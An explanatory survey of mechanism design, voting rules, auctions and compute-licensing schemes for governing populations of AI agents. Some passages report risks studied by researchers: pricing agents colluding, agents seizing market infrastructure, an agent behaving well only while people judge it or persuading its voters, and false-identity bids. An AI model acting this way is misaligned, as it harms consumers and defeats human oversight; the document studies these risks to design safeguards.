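# Mechanism design, governance rules and impact assessments as ways to control populations of AI agents

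## What it means to control agents through incentives and rules

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually for a person or organisation, called its principal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention agents that trade million-dollar assets and agents that recommend actions to commanders in battle. As more people and firms deploy agents, those with different principals increasingly interact in markets, in negotiations and on shared networks. Nobody programs all of these agents, so nobody can make the whole population behave by writing better code, but a designer can set the terms on which they interact by deciding which actions are open to them and what rewards or penalties follow. The designer might be the operator of a marketplace, a regulator, or a company that runs a team of agents.

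The designer controls agents indirectly. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) compare the designer to an employer who cannot watch the staff all day. The employer cannot dictate what workers privately know or do, but influences the result by choosing the rules they work under.

### A game in which sensible choices go wrong

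Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their payoffs, A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

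If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it is at least as good as any other choice whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. But if both cooperated, each would get 2. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate.

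Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide later, and then cancel the rest. This would give one user more choice, but if every assistant did it, nobody could find a table and restaurants couldn't trust their bookings. People could always have done this by telephone, but the tedium deterred them, and an assistant removes it.

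Language models do fall into such dilemmas. In GovSim, a benchmark that Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, groups of models shared a lake of fish, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Those models are old now, so the figure is a poor guide to how current ones would do, but any model would have the same incentive to overuse a shared resource.

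### Starting from the wanted outcome

Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls mechanism design the "engineering" side of economic theory. The designer first chooses the desired outcome, then asks whether some set of rules would lead self-interested participants to it, whereas game theorists normally start from a game and work out what the players will do. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what agents report or do into outcomes and payments.

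Suppose the dilemma above includes a fine *f* for defecting. Defecting then yields 3 − *f* against a cooperator and 1 − *f* against a defector, while cooperating still yields 2 and 0. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the dominant strategy, and then nobody pays it. But this was easy only because the designer knew the payoffs and could see who had defected.

The designer usually lacks information that the participants have. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and how they rank the fuels depends on whether they give more weight to the present or the future. The authority doesn't know which they give more weight to, though Alice and Bob do.

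| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Fuel the authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present matters most** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| **Future matters most** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority wants a fuel that Alice and Bob both rank first or second. Suppose it asks them which row of the table holds. If they agree, it follows their answer, and if they don't, it tosses a coin between oil and gas. Alice prefers gas to oil in both rows, so she always answers "future", while Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "present". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and picks the wrong fuel half the time.

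In Maskin's better mechanism, Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right, and neither has to report the facts. Top and Left together give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. When the present matters most, Left is dominant for Bob because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice can work this out, and she prefers oil to nuclear power, so she plays Top and the outcome is oil. When the future matters most, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob's best reply is Right, and the outcome is gas. The authority gets the fuel it wanted in both cases without learning which case it was in.

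Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting honestly and following instructions. The coin-toss mechanism fails that test because a consumer can gain by lying. Maskin's replacement meets a related standard, since the consumers' selfish choices lead to the authority's goal, but it requires Alice and Bob each to know the other's ranking and trust the other to act on it.

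### The control loop, and where the comparison breaks down

In an engineering control loop, a device repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. These parts apply fairly well to a population of agents.

| Part of the loop | Heated room | Agents fishing a shared lake |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 °C | a fish stock that lasts |
| Measurement | thermometer | fish counts and reported catches |
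| Controller | thermostat | the designer's rule for setting a fee |
| Means of action | boiler | a fee on each fish, or a cap on catches |
| Disturbance | an open window | a poor breeding season, new boats |

The trouble is that agents, unlike a room with a thermostat, plan around their designer. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) raised this objection against economists who hoped to use control theory to run economies. Its simplest example is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built. People build there anyway because they expect the government to put up levees once there are houses to protect.

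Suppose, using invented numbers, that a house on the plain is worth 3 to its owner, a levee costs the public 5, and a flood without a levee does 10 of damage to the owner. Once the house exists, society does better with a levee (3 − 5 = −2) than without one (3 − 10 = −7). An owner who expects the levee gains 3 by building, so they build, and society ends at −2. If the government had bound itself never to build levees, the owner would have expected −7 and stayed away, and society would have ended at 0. Society therefore does worse when the government makes the best choice at each moment than when it commits in advance to building no levees.

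Let *x*₁ be what the agents do now and *π*₂ the policy that comes later. A controller that waits to pick the best *π*₂ treats *x*₁ as settled, so it leaves out the effect of the expected *π*₂ on *x*₁, multiplied by the effect of *x*₁ on welfare. The omission is harmless only if the agents ignore future policy or if their early decisions make no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that agents can partly predict the policy, which is easy for software that can read a published rule.

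Kydland and Prescott concluded in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that control theory has no application to economic planning when expectations are rational. That conclusion is too broad for a designer of rules. They recommended comparing possible rules by the behaviour each would bring about, choosing a good one and keeping to it, and a designer can choose the rule for a feedback loop in the same way. The loop fails if its design assumes that the agents' present habits will not change.

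Measurement is also a weak point. In the lake example, the agents report their own catches, and an agent that pays a fee per fish gains by reporting fewer. Such a control loop therefore needs incentive compatibility as much as an auction does.

### Payoffs, possible actions and permission

A fee on fish changes payoffs by making some actions expensive, but every action remains possible. A net that physically cannot hold more than the quota limits which actions are possible, and no agent can pay to get around that limit. Rauba and colleagues include both kinds of control in their definition of a mechanism, which has a decision rule that fixes what can happen and a transfer rule that assigns payments and penalties.

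A ban can work through sanctions or prevention. A sanction penalises an agent after it breaks the ban. This changes the agent's payoffs, but the agent may still break the ban if it gains more than the penalty takes away. Prevention makes the forbidden action impossible or without effect. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes prevention for a building's control system, so that a heating command that breaks the rules would never reach the boiler.

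The choice between paying agents and blocking their actions depends partly on cost. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), blocking is at least as good as paying if ruling out the more tempting actions costs no more than inducing the agent to give them up. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent loses 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does (it gets 2 instead of 3, or 0 instead of 1). A designer who uses rewards must therefore pay each agent at least 1, so blocking defection is better if it costs less than that. Fining defection instead avoids this payment, provided the agents cannot simply leave.

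Payments and blocks both act on the agents, but the consequences may fall on others. Suppose A and B are two shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The outcome (2, 2) is then good for the shops and bad for their customers, whose losses the table omits. To catch such losses, somebody has to estimate the system's effects on people before it runs, and permission to run it has to depend on that estimate. Impact assessments serve this purpose, giving the designer a form of control that neither fees nor blocks provide.

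### Where the ideas came from

Mechanism design grew out of a debate about socialism. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning could match free markets and perhaps beat them, while Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. According to Eric Maskin, the debate frustrated the economist Leonid Hurwicz because nobody had defined terms such as "decentralization". Hurwicz supplied definitions in papers published in 1960 and 1972, and also introduced incentive compatibility in this work. Roger Myerson published his theory of optimal auctions in 1981, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics.

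In Moscow, V. N. Burkov reached similar results from control engineering. His theory of active systems, which he began in 1969 at the Institute of Control Sciences, treats an organisation as a controlled system whose parts have their own goals. Managers set plans and bonuses, while subordinates report what they can do and then choose what to do. Burkov's "fair play principle" offers each subordinate a menu of plans that its own report cannot change, and assigns it the plan that would suit it best if the report were true, so it gains nothing by lying. In the 1980s, Kazakh researchers working with the Moscow institute used planning mechanisms of this kind in metal-producing enterprises. Novikov, who comes from this school, finds that the two traditions did not cite each other in their early years, although their central results correspond closely.

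One project at Stanford aimed to fill a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each with a different programmer. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, thought it unrealistic to put one person in charge of all the programs, and wasteful to have the robots negotiate at every near-collision. They proposed social laws, restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. Such laws limit the robots' freedom, sometimes severely. One law prevents collisions by sending every robot along the same snaking route through an *n*-by-*n* grid, but a robot may then need on the order of *n*² steps to reach the square next to it. A subtler law, for robots that can sense their neighbours, allows nearly optimal paths. Finding useful laws automatically is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method does it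 quickly for every large case.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also assumed that everyone obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that following some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. In that case, social laws need incentives or enforcement. Electronic institutions, which Esteva and colleagues described in 2001, enforce the rules in software, using a machine-readable list of roles and norms and a layer of programs that admits agents and applies sanctions. Cooperative AI, a broader research programme that Dafoe and colleagues set out in 2020, studies how to build AI systems that help people, agents or mixtures of the two solve cooperation problems, for instance through mediators and binding contracts.

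### Why sound agents do not guarantee a sound population

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of a population by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The failure is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions, but either model would have driven competently among models trained on the same convention.

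Conflict here means any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. It includes the (1, 1) cell of the prisoner's dilemma and an overfished lake, not only fighting. Collusion is cooperation between agents when others need them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in duopolies. Pricing algorithms can learn to collude for profit even when their developers never intended it.

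An agent can be aligned, meaning that it acts on its principal's values and preferences, and still contribute to any of these problems. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can bring about disastrous outcomes together. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about collusion, in which each agent faithfully pursues the goal it was given and auditing agents one at a time reveals nothing wrong. They propose treating alignment as a property of the whole system and changing the agents' payoffs through a governance graph, a published list of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. Ghoroghi reaches a similar view about buildings, where agents from different vendors share the same heating and wiring.

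The prisoner's dilemma establishes the core of the argument by logic alone, since two agents that serve their principals perfectly still end at (1, 1). How often real agents face such games, and how much damage follows, are empirical questions. Better agents will probably solve some of the problem by themselves. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and greater capability may make the results worse.

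## Deciding the goal, who has a say and how far the designer's power reaches

The energy authority in Maskin's example knew whom it served, had already decided that both consumers should get a fuel they could accept, and could impose the result. A designer of rules for AI agents often has to settle whom the rules serve, what outcome they should produce and what the designer can enforce before choosing any fee or fine.

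### Which agents the designer can reach

A company can rewrite the instructions of its own agents but not those of its supplier's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The Australian government paid for the report, but the report does not commit the government to any policy.

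| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent | an insurer's agents sort and assess claims | the insurer, on every part of the system |
| **Federated governance:** several organisations accept shared rules | a buyer's agent bargains with a supplier's agent in a marketplace | each firm on its own agent, and the marketplace on what passes between them |
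| **Open environment:** no common authority | an agent uses a tool it found in a public directory | each owner on its own agent; anything wider takes collective action |

Reid and colleagues illustrate the federated tier with an order for coffee. Both agents hold the same record, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Neither firm can fix this by improving its own agent. The firms need an agreed vocabulary, which a marketplace can require for entry.

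In an open environment, an owner can limit what its own agent can do and treat every stranger as possibly hostile. But nobody can order the strangers' agents to stop, or issue identities that all of them must carry.

An agent's tier depends on where its owner deploys it, not on how capable it is. The tier can change without the owner noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built for human callers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. A designer at one of those platforms would have great power on that platform but almost none elsewhere.

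### Sealed and open agent economies

A market can affect people who never entered it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "permeability" for how much an agent market and the human economy affect each other. They cite the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped send US share prices plunging within minutes. A similar crash in a permeable agent market could wipe out people's savings, while one in a sealed market of test agents would cost nobody any money.

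A completely sealed market would also be useless, since agents create value by booking real hotels and buying real goods. Permeability is therefore a matter of degree, and one way to reduce it is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident if the present course continues. Permeability depends on everyone's choices, so no single actor controls it. For instance, if one marketplace required a person to approve every payment, impatient customers could take their agents to one that did not.

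Several of the same researchers have proposed a fuller set of safeguards. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are concerned that a network of specialised agents could become generally intelligent even though no single agent in it is. They arrange their safeguards in four layers:

- **Market design** sets the terms of interaction, for example through controlled channels to the outside world, charges for harm to others and automatic halts.
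- **Baseline agent safety** sets entry standards for each agent, such as resistance to attack and a reliable way to shut it down.
- **Monitoring and oversight** looks for dangers that appear only in the group, such as a cluster of agents that is rapidly gaining resources.
- **Regulatory mechanisms** add legal liability, insurance and international agreements from outside the market.

The case for layers depends on their failing for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, all four layers will miss the same event only once in 10,000 times, but if the same fault disables them all, they will miss it once in ten. Some dependence seems hard to avoid, because the monitors read data that the market's own systems produce, and liability relies on the market's register of who owns which agent. Tomašev and colleagues recognise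 a related danger, that powerful people or the agents themselves could take control of the central infrastructure and use it against its purpose. They also concede that every channel to the outside world makes the market more useful but harder to contain, and that agents could overwhelm the people assigned to check what passes through. Many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

### What to maximise

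Suppose the designer can set rules for the shared lake from the previous section. The designer could auction fishing rights or give everyone an equal share. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Fleet owners | Restaurants | Villagers who fish for food | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auction** | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| **Equal shares** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |

A welfare function is a formula that ranks such outcomes. A designer who adds up the payoffs will prefer the auction, 19 to 14, but one who looks only at the worst-off group will prefer equal shares, 4 to 1. Choosing equal shares lowers the total payoff by 5 out of 19, or about 26%. Economists call this proportional loss the price of fairness.

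Both formulas assume that a payoff of 1 means the same for every group. If we measure the villagers' payoffs in units a tenth of the size, they become 10 under the auction and 40 under equal shares. The sums are now 28 and 50, which favours equal shares, while the lowest payoffs are 8 and 5, which favours the auction. Both results are reversed, although only the units have changed. Multiplying the payoffs avoids this problem, since equal shares win by 100 to 80 in the original units and by 1,000 to 800 in the new ones. But multiplying requires an agreed zero point for each group, such as its position before there were any rules.

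The designer may be able to avoid choosing a welfare function. If it holds the auction and moves 3 from the fleet owners to the villagers, the payoffs become 7, 8 and 4. Nobody is worse off than under equal shares, and the sum is still 19. To do this, the designer needs the power to tax one group and pay another, and a way to tell who is a villager. The choice of welfare function therefore matters most when the designer's power is limited.

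Another approach is to equalise what people start with and let them trade. Tomašev and colleagues take up the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone has the same budget. Each user's agent would get an equal amount of the market's currency to bid for computing power, data or priority. On this view, the result is fair if it passes the "envy test": no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Say two users start with 100 credits each, and one buys a room by the beach for 70 while the other buys a flat by the station for 30. The result passes if the first user wouldn't prefer the flat with 70 credits left over and the second wouldn't prefer the room with 30.

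*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that equal budgets do not make agents equally good at bargaining. Baronchelli describes a test of this at Anthropic in December 2025, when Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and for $65 when a stronger one did. In a survey afterwards, people with the weaker model rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger model did. A lack of envy is therefore weak evidence of fairness when people cannot see what a better agent would have got them.

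### Who chooses the rule

Owners authorise their agents to make bargains, but thousands of bargains together produce going prices and standard terms that no owner authorised. Baronchelli argues that this leaves open who may set or challenge those terms. In an experiment he worked on, language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. Whole populations came to prefer one name even when no agent showed that preference by itself.

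One remedy is to let everyone affected by the rule vote on it, including people who have no agent. Suppose there is a third option for the lake, a cap on the price of fish. Each group sends one delegate, who casts all the group's votes for a single option, and the option with the most votes wins.

| | Fleet owners (40 votes) | Restaurants (35 votes) | Villagers (25 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auction** | 10 | 8 | 1 |
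| **Equal shares** | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Price cap** | 3 | 9 | 2 |

If all three delegates vote for their favourite, the auction wins with 40 votes and the villagers get 1. But if the villagers' delegate hides their real preference and votes for the price cap, the cap wins with 60 votes and the villagers get 2.

Changing how votes are counted does not remove the problem of strategic voting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. If no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win always wins. So the designer cannot make an ordinary vote among three or more objectives both safe from strategic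 voting and responsive to more than one person.

There are several ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, but somebody has to choose those options. At the lake, the auction beats equal shares by 75 to 25, equal shares beat the price cap by 65 to 35, and the price cap beats the auction by 60 to 40. Whoever removes one option from the ballot can therefore decide which of the three wins.

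A vote on a single number is safer from manipulation, though few disputes about goals reduce to one number. If three voters want catch limits of 10, 20 and 60 tonnes, and each prefers limits closer to their own, the designer can adopt the middle one. The voter who wants 60 gains nothing by asking for 90, because the middle request is still 20. If the designer used the average instead, the same lie would raise the limit from 30 to 40.

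The designer can also use a mechanism that doesn't give everyone a dominant strategy, as Maskin's energy authority did when it relied on Alice and Bob knowing each other's rankings. The theorem establishes that a profitable lie exists in some situation, but not that voters will find it. People often lack the information or patience to do so, though agents that vote on their behalf may have more of both.

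### Paying for a decision to let an agent run

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives the affected people a narrower choice, which is whether a particular agent may run for the next period and with how much computing power. For an agent that allocates electricity in a town, outside evaluators certify before each period the most computing power it can safely use, and its operator deposits a bond. Residents then pledge money, or credits issued for the purpose, either to authorise the agent or to halt it.

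The scheme does not simply add up the pledges on each side. It takes the square root of each pledge, adds the roots and squares the total:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters pledge 4 each and one objector pledges 36. The supporters win with less money, 20 against 36, because the scoring rewards breadth of support. Their score is (5 × 2)² = 100, while the objector's is 6² = 36.

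The agent may start only if its supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the objectors' score by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough for it to continue, which prevents it from switching on and off with every small change of opinion. Suppose the minimum is 50, the margin is 40 to start and 20 to continue, each point of net support releases 10 hours of computing, and the certified ceiling is 500 hours. If one supporter drops out after each period, this happens:

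| Period | Supporters' score | Objector's score | Net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (five supporters) | 100 | 36 | 64 | starts with 500 hours, because the ceiling cuts 640 |
| **2** (four supporters) | 64 | 36 | 28 | continues with 280 hours |
| **3** (three supporters) | 36 | 36 | 0 | halts |

A signed compute licence, a digital permit that names the model, its budget and its dates, puts the decision into effect. The chip itself checks the licence and stops when the budget or time runs out, so the operator cannot ignore the vote. Whoever holds the key that signs these licences has the final say, and Chandra and colleagues make trust in the key's holder a basic assumption.

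Participants can also earn rewards for forecasting whether the agent will cause harm. If someone can later establish what happened, the scheme scores forecasts against the outcome. A common scoring rule penalises the squared error. Someone who believes the risk is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.20 for reporting zero and 0.25 for reporting 50%, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. If nobody can establish the outcome, the scheme instead scores each person's report against other people's, using a formula that makes honesty the best strategy if the others are honest too. Forecasts do not enter the formula that authorises the agent, so they can affect the decision only by changing what people pledge.

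If the agent does not run, everyone gets their pledge back, plus a bonus that is larger for those who pledged early. The bonus must stay small, because a supporter who values the agent at 10 and pledges 4 gains 6 if it runs, and would prefer that it not run if the bonus were 7. If the agent runs, the pledges pay for computing and oversight. If an inquiry then finds harm, the bond goes to the objectors who suffered it.

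These payment rules seem hard on objectors. An objector who loses the vote also loses their pledge, which helps pay for the agent they opposed. Someone who expects to lose may prefer to stay silent, but only people who pledged against the agent can be compensated from the bond.

Chandra and colleagues prove that the agent starts exactly when the square-root formula, applied to the agent's true value to each person, favours it by the required margin. The proof assumes that participants know one another's valuations and settle on an efficient equilibrium. Chandra and colleagues report no trial with real people.

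They acknowledge other limits. The scheme suits an agent with a definable community, reversible effects and results that somebody can check, such as one that manages a town's grid, but not general consumer chatbots, personal assistants or weapons. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but finding harm takes an audit or something like a court. Willingness to pay is not the same as welfare, the square roots only partly correct for differences in wealth, and low turnout weakens the result. The model also covers only one agent. With several, the licences would have to share a ceiling, and one agent's effects could change what another is worth.

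The scheme assumes that somebody has decided who belongs to the electorate and has checked that each member is a distinct person. Without that check, the objector who pledged 36 could pose as three people pledging 12 each, raising the objectors' score from 36 to 108, above the supporters' 100. Networks of agents face this risk. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals.

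Chandra and colleagues think the deepest problem is that the agent may influence the people who vote on it. It could persuade them directly, or behave well only while they are forming their opinions. The researchers propose judging harm by verified outcomes rather than popularity, and separating the agent's operation from its governance, but they do not claim that this solves the problem. The square-root formula, which restrains a rich objector, may even make the problem worse, because the agent gains most by winning a little support from many people. An agent with a score of 100 would reach 144 by talking one new person into pledging 4, but only about 117 by persuading an existing supporter to double a pledge of 4.

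## Choosing prices and allocations that make honest reports pay

Suppose three AI agents want the next hour on a server that can run one job at a time. The hour is worth 10 to agent A's principal, 7 to B's and 4 to C's. The server's operator wants the hour to go where it is worth most, but only the agents know these figures. If the operator simply asks, every agent gains by naming an enormous number.

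Charging the winner its own bid stops agents from exaggerating, but it makes them guess each other's bids. If A bids its true value of 10 and wins, it gains nothing, so it will bid less, ideally just above B's bid. If A guesses that B will bid 5 and offers 6, but B offers 6.50, the hour goes to B even though A values it more.

### The second-price auction

The economist William Vickrey published a solution in 1961 in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, A pays 7 for the hour, which it values at 10, and so gains 3.

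Honest bidding is a dominant strategy here. To prove this, suppose an agent has value *v* and the highest other bid is *p*. If the agent bids more than *p*, it wins and pays *p*. If it bids less, it gets nothing and pays nothing.

- If *p* is below *v*, the honest bid wins and gains *v* − *p*. Any other bid above *p* gains the same amount, because the agent's own bid doesn't affect the price, and any bid below *p* gains nothing. Agent A faces a *p* of 7, so it gains 3 whether it bids 8, 10 or 100, and loses that gain if it bids 6.
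- If *p* is above *v*, the honest bid loses and the agent ends at zero. Bidding above *p* would win the hour at more than it is worth. Agent B faces a *p* of 10, so a bid of 11 would cost it 3.
- If *p* equals *v*, winning and losing are both worth zero, so no bid does better than the honest one.

The agent doesn't know which case it is in, but the same bid is best in all of them. Ausubel and Milgrom point out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that this also saves bidders the expense of finding out about their competitors.

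### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 developed related payments for decisions that affect many people at once. The general scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, can allocate any number of different items. Each agent reports what every possible allocation is worth to it, and the operator picks the allocation *a* with the highest total. Agent *i* then pays

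*pᵢ* = maxₓ ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*x*) − ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ *vⱼ*(*a*)

The first term is the most the other agents could have got between them if *i* had wanted nothing, and the second is what they actually get. The difference is the loss *i* imposes on the others. In the single-hour auction, the others could have got 7 without A and get 0 with it, so A pays 7.

Now suppose the operator has a morning hour and an afternoon hour to allocate. The values come from an example in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002).

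| | Morning only | Afternoon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **C** | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Giving the morning to A and the afternoon to C yields a total of 14, which beats the 12 from giving both to B. Without A, the best choice would be to give both to B, for 12. With A, C gets 7 and B gets nothing, so A pays the difference, 12 − 7 = 5. C pays 5 by the same calculation, and B pays nothing.

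A's payoff is its own value for the chosen allocation, plus the value the others report for that allocation, minus the first term of the formula, which A cannot influence. A therefore does best when the operator maximises the sum of A's true value and the others' reported values. The operator does this when A reports the truth, so honesty is dominant.

Ausubel and Milgrom explain that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only direct-reporting mechanism that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, always picks the best allocation, and involves no payments to or from losers. A designer who wants different payments has to give up at least one of these properties.

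The proof also assumes that the operator finds the best allocation, but finding it can take too long when there are many items. If the software finds only a fairly good allocation, an agent may gain by sending a false report that steers the software to a better one. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) simulated a market with 90 agents at full capacity. In all ten runs, an agent's best report was false, although the payment formula had not changed.

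### Auctions for a model's time and for its words

Most large providers of language models sell faster service in two or three fixed-price tiers. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users instead bid for their place in the queue and pay VCG prices. But a server works faster when it handles requests with the same opening text one after another, because it can reuse stored computations. The auction therefore keeps such requests together and serves the group with the highest average bid first.

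Suppose three requests about one document carry bids of 8, 2 and 2 for moving from the back of the queue to the front, and an unrelated request carries a bid of 5. The group's average bid is 4, so the unrelated request goes first, ahead of even the request with the bid of 8. Moving the unrelated request from last place to first gains 5. Each request in the group falls back one place, a third of the distance from front to back, so the group's total loss is (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4.

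Harris and colleagues tested this on a real server with simulated bids. Compared with an order that ignored bids, total value rose by 12 to 18.6% when bids were unrelated to the groups, and by up to 100% in other cases, with almost no change in the average wait. Sorting by bid alone produced even more value but made the average wait up to 12 times as long. The simulated users always bid honestly, so the test did not measure whether real agents would do the same.

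An agent with a limited budget can do worse by bidding honestly. If it has 7 left to spend, it might bid its true value of 8 for an hour, win it at a price of 7 and gain 1, then be unable to pay 2 for a later hour worth 10. Harris and colleagues therefore built a bidding agent that scales down all its bids when it is spending too fast. When simulated users bid this way, total value was about 10% lower than in one-off auctions.

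Similar auctions can influence what a model writes. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting et al., 2023) proposes an auction for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at one step. Each advertiser's model proposes probabilities for the next token and bids a single number, and the mechanism blends the proposals. If a higher bid always moves the blend towards what that advertiser wants, second-price-style payments are possible. But *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that bidding on every token takes a lot of communication. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) allows one auction per sentence or paragraph instead. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model itself to weigh bids against the user's experience, though the usual incentive properties then hold only approximately. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) chooses a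 single winning advertiser while the model writes, and proves a form of dominant-strategy honesty and nearly optimal welfare. Readers do not bid in any of these auctions, so the quality of the answer depends on how much weight the designer gives to quality.

### Whether language models bid honestly

A language model may not report honestly even when a proof shows that honesty is its best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran the same kind of auction 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other bid close to its value but matched it exactly only once. The item still went to the right agent every time.

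Small departures from honest bidding do little harm if everyone makes the same ones. If A, B and C all bid a third less than their values, A still wins. But if only A's model does this, A bids 6.67 and loses to B, who bids 7. A market that mixes models from different vendors may therefore allocate worse than one where every agent runs on the same flawed model.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether a different interface would help. Three agents running on the same model each received a value between $0 and $49. In one version, they submitted sealed bids in a second-price auction. In the other, a clock showed a rising price, and each agent chose at every step whether to stay or leave, without learning when others left. The last agent remaining won and paid the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Honest play leads to essentially the same winner and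 price in both versions. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

| | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average and did better in the clock auction. The averages understate some errors because bids that are too high cancel out bids that are too low. Claude's sealed bids missed its value by about $2 on average, counting misses in either direction.

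The clock auction is obviously strategy-proof, a term the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. At any point where an agent could depart from the honest plan, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. For example, an agent with a value of 10 that sees a price of 6 gets exactly zero if it leaves now, and can't end below zero if it stays and plans to leave at 10. Sealed bids lack this property. An honest bid of 10 might win nothing, while a bid of 8 might win at a price of 1, so the agent can see that honesty is best only by comparing the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

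The models' written plans suggest where they went wrong. The most common plan for the sealed auction was to keep a profit margin by bidding just below the value, which is sensible when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o stated such an intention about as often when the winner paid the second-highest bid (68% of plans) as when the winner paid its own (66%).

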